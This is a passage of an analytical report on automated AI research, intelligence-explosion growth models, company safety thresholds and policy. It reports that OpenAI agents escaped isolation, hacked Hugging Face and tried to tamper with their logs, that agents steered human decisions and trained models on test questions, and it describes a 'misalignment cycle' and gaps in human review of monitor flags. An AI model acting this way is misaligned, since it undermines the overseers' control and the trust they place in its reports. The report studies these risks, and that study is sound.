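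METR's investigation at Anthropic supports the claim that insiders have better evidence, and it suggests that companies sometimes understate their progress. Field adds that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement warning that their companies could be close to automating AI research and asking the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling its pace. That would be an odd request if they only wanted to attract investors. But people who work together and see the same results don't form independent opinions, so the large number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems.

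Insiders' estimates also feed into forecasts that look independent. The AI Futures Project based its doubling time on surveys of Anthropic staff, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group argues that staff may exaggerate, but that a steady bias wouldn't change the growth rate. That holds if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate their whole speed by the same factor. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the first survey's 1.25 by that factor would turn it into a slowdown of 17%, from which no doubling time can be calculated. The first survey also covered only heavy users of Claude Code, unlike the second, and the group compared its median with a different kind of average from the second. Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time than the surveys imply, partly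 in deference to two other forecasters.

METR's time horizons have an even wider influence. Field's participants cited them as a sign to watch, Clark uses them as one of his main pieces of evidence, and one of the three methods behind the AI Futures dates uses them. If horizons on tidy, checkable tasks overstate what AI can do in real research, all these forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

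## Models of whether automation speeds up AI progress

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so he concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's conclusion also requires that the improvements not get smaller or take longer to find. Otherwise, progress would slow down even if each machine were better than the last. Good also assumed a machine that beats people at everything. Current systems do only part of the research, and partial automation needs a different calculation from full automation.

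### Speeding up part of the work

For partial automation, the simplest tool is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer program. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 80 days' worth of the work by a factor of ten. That part now takes eight days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the overall speed-up can't exceed a factor of five.

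The share p is based on the time the work took before automation. Anthropic's finding that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code doesn't mean that p is 0.8, because researchers also spent time planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results.

Once AI has sped up most of the work, taking over new tasks helps more than doing the old ones faster. In the example, making AI ten times faster again raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Automating half of the remaining work at the original AI speed instead raises it to 5.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both effects in a growth model, where better technology yields more AI research per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

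Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep the same mix of tasks. They would probably do more of the tasks that automation had sped up, so the gain could be larger than the formula predicts. But the formula describes a one-time speedup, after which research stays 3.6 times as fast as before. Progress would keep speeding up only if each improvement helped produce the next.

### Feedback and diminishing returns

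Economists model this feedback with an equation for software efficiency, A. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, where better algorithms cut the training needed to match the original model by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A standard form of the equation is:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A reduces the growth rate by 29%.

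So far, companies have made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. If AI did all the research, research effort could grow without more people or chips, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If S grows in proportion to A, then A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises only if λ/β is greater than 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 52% through extra effort and cuts it by 29% because ideas get harder to find, for a net gain of about 7%. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

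| Exponents | λ/β | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | about 45 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | 0.8 | 11.2 months | about 84 months |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so steadily that A would become infinite after about 90 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth. A couldn't actually become infinite, because there is a limit to what any set of chips can do. Returns to research must fall as software approaches that limit, but nobody knows how far away it is.

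The bottom row's pace is comparable to past progress. It reaches ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement, in seven years. People took about as long to achieve the 700-fold improvement on GPT-2, with rapidly growing staff and compute.

The initial speed of progress can matter more than the ratio. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect a fast start because a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They calculate that if the first doubling took three days and the ratio were 0.9, the first year would still bring about five years' worth of progress at the 2025 rate, and the second year about one and a half. Society would have very little time to adapt in that first year, even though progress was slowing throughout.

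### Estimates of the returns to research

Under steady growth, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate it from the past, before any AI system has automated the work. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, all from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
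| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these fields to current AI, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the ratio could be above or below 1. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. That count misses people who don't publish and treats all authors as equally productive. The efficiency data also describe how much compute it took to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run one.

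Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Including gains from better post-training and scaffolds, as well as from better training algorithms, might double the ratio. Including new abilities that don't appear in efficiency data might double it again. Their best guess for current AI research is therefore between 1 and 4. However, all the historical progress took place while compute was growing, and some of it may have depended on that growth, so they reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

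These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and any one of them is large enough to move the ratio across 1. The evidence makes an acceleration a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that one is more likely than not. In a follow-up study, Davidson and Houlden treat the ratio as one of four uncertain quantities, along with the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software and the loss from working in parallel.

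### Compute for experiments

Better software can multiply the number of AI researchers, but it doesn't produce more chips for their experiments. To include compute as a second input, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how much effort grows if compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

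| Increase in labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

When σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. The formula in that column is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, where experiments are the part of the work that nobody can speed up.

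If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without help from AI. If σ is above 1, the condition no longer depends on compute and is again that λ exceeds β.

When σ is exactly 1, adding labour does less to offset the rising difficulty of ideas, and progress accelerates only if (1−γ)λ > β. With γ = 0.5, the accelerating example above (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5) slows down instead, and ten doublings take about 121 months rather than 45. Ajeya Cotra's calculation for Anthropic assumed the same square-root relationship between labour and discovery.

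Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what companies bought. As chips get cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher. They estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. That estimate would make labour and compute good substitutes.

But the models grew over the same period. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, its price rose even while the price of each calculation fell. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The same data therefore suggest either that AI progress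 could accelerate explosively or that a lack of experiments would strictly limit it, depending on whether the input is measured as raw compute or as near-frontier experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%, which would mean nine times as much for experiments as for final training. The error would affect the estimates of σ only if the ratio changed over the years.

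Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a fixed stock of chips might not stop progress. Efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Plentiful AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts and end it as soon as the result is clear. It could also focus on scaffolds and prompts, which take little compute to test.

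The arguments that experiments can be smaller or use less compute are weaker if experiments have to stay close to the scale of the best model. When a company uses an efficiency gain to train a more capable model, a near-frontier experiment takes up as large a share of its chips as before. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs increases the number of useful experiments only once, so that ability would have to keep improving to prevent a bottleneck. Extrapolation can also fail. For example, one of the agents' ideas for supervising stronger models brought no clear gain in Anthropic's production system.

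A related problem is that some algorithms help only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others in which pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until a company had enough training compute to exploit them, and progress with a fixed stock of chips would stop. But companies may have found such algorithms because they were looking for ways to use their growing compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small training runs.

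Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson argue that this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as training runs keep getting shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 25% less time, they fit into eight months. But a company then has to use part of every efficiency gain to shorten the next run, which leaves less for making the model more capable.

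### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to settle exactly how labour and compute combine. They ask how strongly each step in the feedback loop responds to the one before. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress can keep accelerating without growth in other inputs if:

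return to research × effect of capability on effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is again λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anthropic adapted for its AECI. Across past models, a 2.72-fold increase in training compute was associated with a rise of about 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

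There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining term, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For AI progress to accelerate in a self-sustaining way, each extra ECI point, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when AI had no clear benefit for engineers, scores 16 points less than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

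The 9% figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one input to research. If research effort rises with the square root of labour, a fourfold gain in productivity only doubles effort, and 9% per point becomes about 4%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

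The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting post-training and other improvements. With that figure, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, below the 9%. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

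Under the original threshold, the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 16 points makes research effort almost 12 times as large (e^(16/6.5) ≈ 11.7). Anthropic's staff gave about the same multiple for their own productivity in October, but the polls were informal and concerned a newer model, for which the required multiple is probably higher. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

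METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is consistent with the calculation. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if staff and compute stopped growing, and both could still grow at Anthropic. The measured doubling could be a one-off gain from better tools, of the kind Amdahl's law describes.

A loop that passes the test could also stall later. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on, the others soon account for most of the cost. Some algorithms, such as kernels that already run close to a chip's maximum speed, have little room for improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can easily reach. In METR's NanoGPT test, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

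AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in the near term is more likely to be limited to easily checked work than to be broad. This narrower acceleration could have modest effects on the economy at first, even if software and mathematics advanced very quickly.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, which doesn't depend on better algorithms. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next models more capable. Because the loops' effects add up, together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. But data centres take longer to build than software, and their builders need power, capital and permission. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

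### The cost of checking improvements

A company also has to pay for testing its ideas, including those that fail. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this cost for agents that try to improve themselves while working through a series of programming and computer tasks. They counted the tokens used for improvement separately from those used for the tasks. The agents could revise their notes, skills or scaffolds between tasks, but the language models' weights stayed fixed.

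One paper compares several published methods with an agent that never changes and with a very simple method of its own. The simple method keeps one note of up to 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, a language model revises the note based on recent failures, and the agent uses the new version without testing it. The table gives average accuracy and total tokens across two sets of tasks and two language models.

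| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Share spent on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | none |
| Simple note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | 0.1% |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the scaffold) | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 65% |
| RRSI (rewrites the scaffold within limits) | 55.0% | 2.73 billion | 65% |
| EvoSkill (builds a library of skills) | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 69% |

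The three elaborate methods used most of their improvement tokens for verification, which meant running old and new versions of the agent on earlier tasks to see which did better. Verification's share of these tokens ranged from 74.8% for Meta-Harness to 93.6% for RRSI. 虎嗅网 reported these figures as shares of the total cost, but verification made up roughly half to three-fifths of all tokens. In one experiment, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had, compared with 182 million to complete all 89 tasks.

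Many of the improvement tokens also went into versions that the agent never used on a later task: 53% for Meta-Harness, 38% for EvoSkill and 24% for RRSI.

The result is strong evidence that self-improvement can cost more than it is worth, but the tests put expensive methods at a disadvantage. On the programming tasks, the agents lost everything they had learned after 15 tasks, so a costly change had little time to pay for itself. A company that used the same scaffold for millions of tasks could easily recover the cost. The differences in accuracy are also small. In one of the four settings, the simple note beat Meta-Harness by 78.7% to 77.5%, a difference of one task out of 89.

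Zhang and colleagues did not study agents that train models. When agents train models, each check can require a training run, so the checks would compete for the same limited supply of chips.

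## Whether the risk changes in kind

If a company automates its research, the dangers people already expect from AI, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, might only arrive sooner, which would be a change in degree. The risk would change in kind if, past some point, safeguards that used to work stopped working, however carefully people applied them.

Even a smooth acceleration can reach a point where a safeguard stops working. Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every six months and needs four months to test each model and repair the faults it finds. The repairs are ready two months before the next model arrives. If progress doubles in speed, a new generation arrives every three months, before the company has finished repairing the last one. At ten times the original speed, a generation lasts about 18 days. How much acceleration a safeguard can withstand depends on how long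 it takes to work, so the safeguards wouldn't all fail at once.

### Arguments for a change in kind

The best-known recent case for taking this seriously is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and call it "a qualitative shift" from the fast but mostly steady progress of recent years. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years to build.

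Their argument starts from the number of automated researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models on RE-Bench produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours:

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run an expert-level AI system at a scale equivalent to 20 million researchers, though they say the figure could be ten times too high or too low. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that the system would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all of its capacity for research rather than for customers. Even one percent of that estimate would be 200,000 researchers, though they would have to share the chips available for experiments.

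Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. If returns to research stay at their historical average in three subfields of AI, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But for two of the three subfields, the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down. The calculation also leaves out limits on compute and data. For both reasons, it is better evidence that a tenfold acceleration is possible than that it is likely.

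At that speed, lawmakers would struggle to keep up. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Between those dates, AI companies would make about two years of progress at twice the old pace, and about a decade's worth at ten times the old pace. AI can also speed up some defences, for example by finding and fixing software faults as fast as attackers find them. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Acceleration is therefore most dangerous where the defence needs more physical work than the attack.

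A second argument is that as the people responsible for noticing problems do less of the research, they have fewer chances to find faults and may lose the expertise to recognise them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describe three kinds of work that companies can hand over to agents: carrying out research, reviewing it, and making the decisions. They find that companies have handed over most of the work of carrying out research and are quickly handing over the reviewing.

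People read very little of the agents' activity, according to Anthropic's figures. Automatic monitors on its most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of these, which is roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most one in a million overall. That could be enough if the monitors were very accurate and the right 50 cases reached reviewers, but Anthropic has not extensively tested the steps that summarise and select cases, so nobody outside the company can tell how many serious ones those steps miss.

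People may also approve decisions without really making them. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people working with them chose it 86% of the time. If there were two equally good options, people would choose each about 50% of the time by chance, so the effect could be large, but its size depends on what they would have chosen without the agent.

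The third argument is that a model could pass its flaws on to its successor. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the training data or sabotage the tests of the next model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". A simple model shows when it would be a change in kind. Suppose each generation gets n new hidden flaws, and each flaw in its predecessor leads to an average of r flaws in the new model after all the checks:

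Fₖ₊₁ = r · Fₖ + n

If r is below 1, the number of flaws settles at n / (1 − r). With ten new flaws per generation, that is 20 flaws for r = 0.5 and 100 for r = 0.9. If flawed models weaken the tests so much that r reaches 1, the number grows without limit, and the same checks no longer contain the problem.

Nobody has measured r. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from one the company had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Agents that post-train models have also cheated by training the models on test questions. These findings make the cycle plausible, but Pistillo and colleagues cite no case in which a model secretly passed a goal of its own to its successor.

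The last argument is that companies, states and branches of government can check one another's power only while none of them can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. Chan and colleagues warn that a small lead in AI could become decisive, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. A small lead could become decisive partly because the same delay matters more when progress is faster. A rival four months behind would lack the equivalent of eight months of progress at the old pace if progress were twice as fast, and more than three years if it were ten times as fast. The leader would also have better automated researchers during those months, which could lengthen its lead.

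### The case for continuity

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Engineers likewise design better computer chips with programs that run on existing chips, and they have done so for decades without losing control of the process.

Chan and colleagues accept the comparison but think it matters how much of the work is automated. A chip-design program speeds up part of an engineer's job, while AI systems could eventually do nearly all of an AI researcher's. This reply is convincing for full automation but weaker for the present, because most of the gain still comes from AI helping people, as past tools did.

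Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have handed over less of the decision-making to AI than any other part of the work. People still set the goals and broad direction of research, and they decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. However, METR saw signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express.

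The other side replies that this could change quickly because people slow the work down. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the sessions would take a fifth as long. A company that keeps people in charge gives up this speed, and it gives up more as agents get better. Whether the risk stays the same in kind then depends on companies' willingness to keep working more slowly, which is a weaker protection than a technical need for people.

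Physical limits are harder to remove. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and experiments need chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement quickly falls towards zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. The result is a good reason to doubt the most extreme predictions, but a change in kind doesn't require infinite growth. In the example at the start of this section, a doubling was enough to make a four-month repair process fail.

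Another objection is that an intelligence explosion would not come from a single machine that keeps redesigning itself. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier explosion was social and that the next one will be too. They may be right about the form, but a society of agents can also be hard to control. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to do in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many public models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

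That incident partly supports both sides. It happened without an intelligence explosion, so dangerous behaviour can arise before research is fully automated, as the advocates of continuity would expect. But the safeguard of isolation failed because the agents could do something that its designers had not prepared for.

Chan and colleagues list further reasons for doubt. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it surpasses people in everything else, which would give society more time to respond. Even a generally superhuman system might have to wait for laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research, at least where people can easily check the results.

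People who expect gradual AI progress can still think it is unsafe. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano long expected AI to take off fairly gradually. In September 2026, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### Co-improvement

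In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta proposed that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments, instead of AI that improves itself. People would learn from the AI and use what they learned to guide it, so both would improve. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be faster as well as safer.

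The evidence on current agents somewhat supports the claim about speed. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents were good at engineering but had poor judgement. A researcher who supplied the judgement might well have got a better paper out of the same experiments.

This advantage lasts only as long as people contribute something the agents can't. After that, a company that keeps people involved will be slower than one that doesn't, and it would need a law or an agreement with its competitors to avoid falling behind. The 86% result is a more immediate problem. People can take part in every decision and still have little influence if they usually accept what the agent recommends. A test of co-improvement would therefore have to measure how often people catch bad proposals as well as how much the team produces.

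### Which kinds of automation matter

None of these arguments applies to most automated machine learning. A program that searches for the best model for reading digits produces a model that only reads digits and can't be used to run the next search. People also define the options the program searches and can test the result on pictures they understand. Evolution and DARTS found better image networks this way, but those networks were no more able to design networks than earlier ones.

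Frontier research is different because a better language model can help build the next one by writing the training code, generating the data and grading the answers. AlphaEvolve is an intermediate case. It uses Gemini and has shortened Gemini's training, but the 1% saving in time is far too small to overwhelm anyone's safeguards.

The amount of automation alone is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A company could automate a million hyperparameter searches without losing any control over its next model, but letting AI decide whether to relax the company's monitoring could matter a great deal. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a company-wide average can hide a closed loop, in which agents run a project entirely by themselves. If AI leads 26% of the work overall, people may be involved in every project, or agents may be running a few alone. The researchers propose reporting the level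 of automation for each type of task and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every step.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a safety framework that sets thresholds for AI research. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

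| Company and level | What triggers it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | AI causes progress to double in speed | Further safety commitments, but no automatic stop |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
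| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same kind of review, and still stronger protection against theft |

The companies' thresholds measure different things. Anthropic's is based on the pace of the whole company, OpenAI's High level on how much a model helps each researcher, and Google DeepMind's automation level on what a model could do by itself. A company could therefore pass one kind of threshold long before another. The doubling that METR measured would be about enough to meet Anthropic's threshold and might count as "substantially" faster under Google DeepMind's, but it is well below the fivefold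 acceleration in OpenAI's Critical level.

Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, and its test based on the speed of AI progress would give a late warning. If progress were five times as fast as in 2024, three months spent confirming the speedup would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. The level's other test, whether an AI is a superhuman research scientist, could give earlier warning, but someone would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

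According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic used to have a binary trigger: past a certain threshold, it would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this rule in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company now says it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. An executive said that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead.

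The remaining commitments are mostly about explaining and reviewing the risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says the three most important are a published risk report every three to six months, a public plan for safety work, and a chance for senior executives, the board and the company's oversight trust to veto big advances in capability. He considers the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. A flexible policy can adapt to unforeseen dangers, but it depends much more on the judgement of people whose company is competing with others.

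None of the three companies is known to have declared that its models have reached a threshold for AI research. Anthropic came closest in early November, when it told investors that it might soon meet its own. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not found any current model to be over the threshold but was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also said it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and create future frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. The company is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it hasn't said which ones.

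It is less clear whether OpenAI has reached its High threshold, which describes a very capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI's "research intern" sounds close to that, but people still have to step in on many of its longer tasks, and such an engineer would probably need less help.

### Detecting a doubling in time

A threshold based on speed is useful only if the company notices crossing it. Suppose its models used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index, with individual models typically scoring about two points above or below the trend. If progress doubles, the newest model will be about four points above the old trend after three months, a gap that one unusually good model could explain. After six months the gap will be about seven or eight points, which is much harder to explain that way. Distinguishing a doubling from a 1.5-fold acceleration takes twice as long as distinguishing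 it from no acceleration, because the gap grows half as fast.

Events at Anthropic fit this picture. METR published its estimate in November 2026, 13 months after the baseline date for its measurement, and its range of 1.3 to 3 still included speed-ups well below a doubling. Other estimates had been lower. As thezvi recalls, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report. According to UA.News, Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't always recognise a significant acceleration immediately and may fail to do so again.

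In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR then found this kind of speedup. The threshold also counts only the acceleration that AI caused, which is even harder to measure.

Whether detection after six months or a year is soon enough depends on how long the response takes. A company can stop a training run within hours. When an OpenAI agent used a loophole in September 2026 to reach an outside chatbot, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that. A new law can take more than a year, so a government that waits for proof of a twofold acceleration would probably act too late. Companies and governments could start the slower measures at the low end of the estimate,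 say at a 1.3-fold acceleration, and hold the more burdensome ones until the evidence is stronger.

Human review can also fail too quickly for a yearly index to show it. If an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 flags and people could process only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Staff could speed up in an emergency, but a growing queue would be an early and easily measured sign that agents were producing work faster than people could review it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report how long people take to review and fix a problem. They also want controlled tests in which someone plants flaws in the agents' work and counts how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security tests its screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens.

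### Policy responses up to December 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the open statement asking for tools to control the speed of automated AI research. By mid-November it had 1,386 signatures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in September. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. The companies that support a slowdown have not yet slowed down on their own. According to thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

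Anthropic has committed to one part of Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access to its models and records. They could see internal models months before the public does. Their value depends on what they may look at and publish. METR's investigation, which was separate from this plan, gives reason for caution. Besides the redactions, Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much compute Anthropic uses for safety was dropped partway through. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September, but the accord is voluntary.

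Disclosure rules have moved more slowly. California and New York have passed laws that require safety frameworks and reports from frontier developers, and the European Union has a code of practice. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that Anthropic's separate framework for complying with such laws has no binding provisions on internal use.

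Several proposals would go further. In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks nationally and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers over AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers over AI to the Secretary of Homeland Security. On 16 November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily. That month, Pistillo and colleagues concluded that existing and proposed rules still largely did not require companies to disclose how much of their research, review and decision-making they had handed over to AI.
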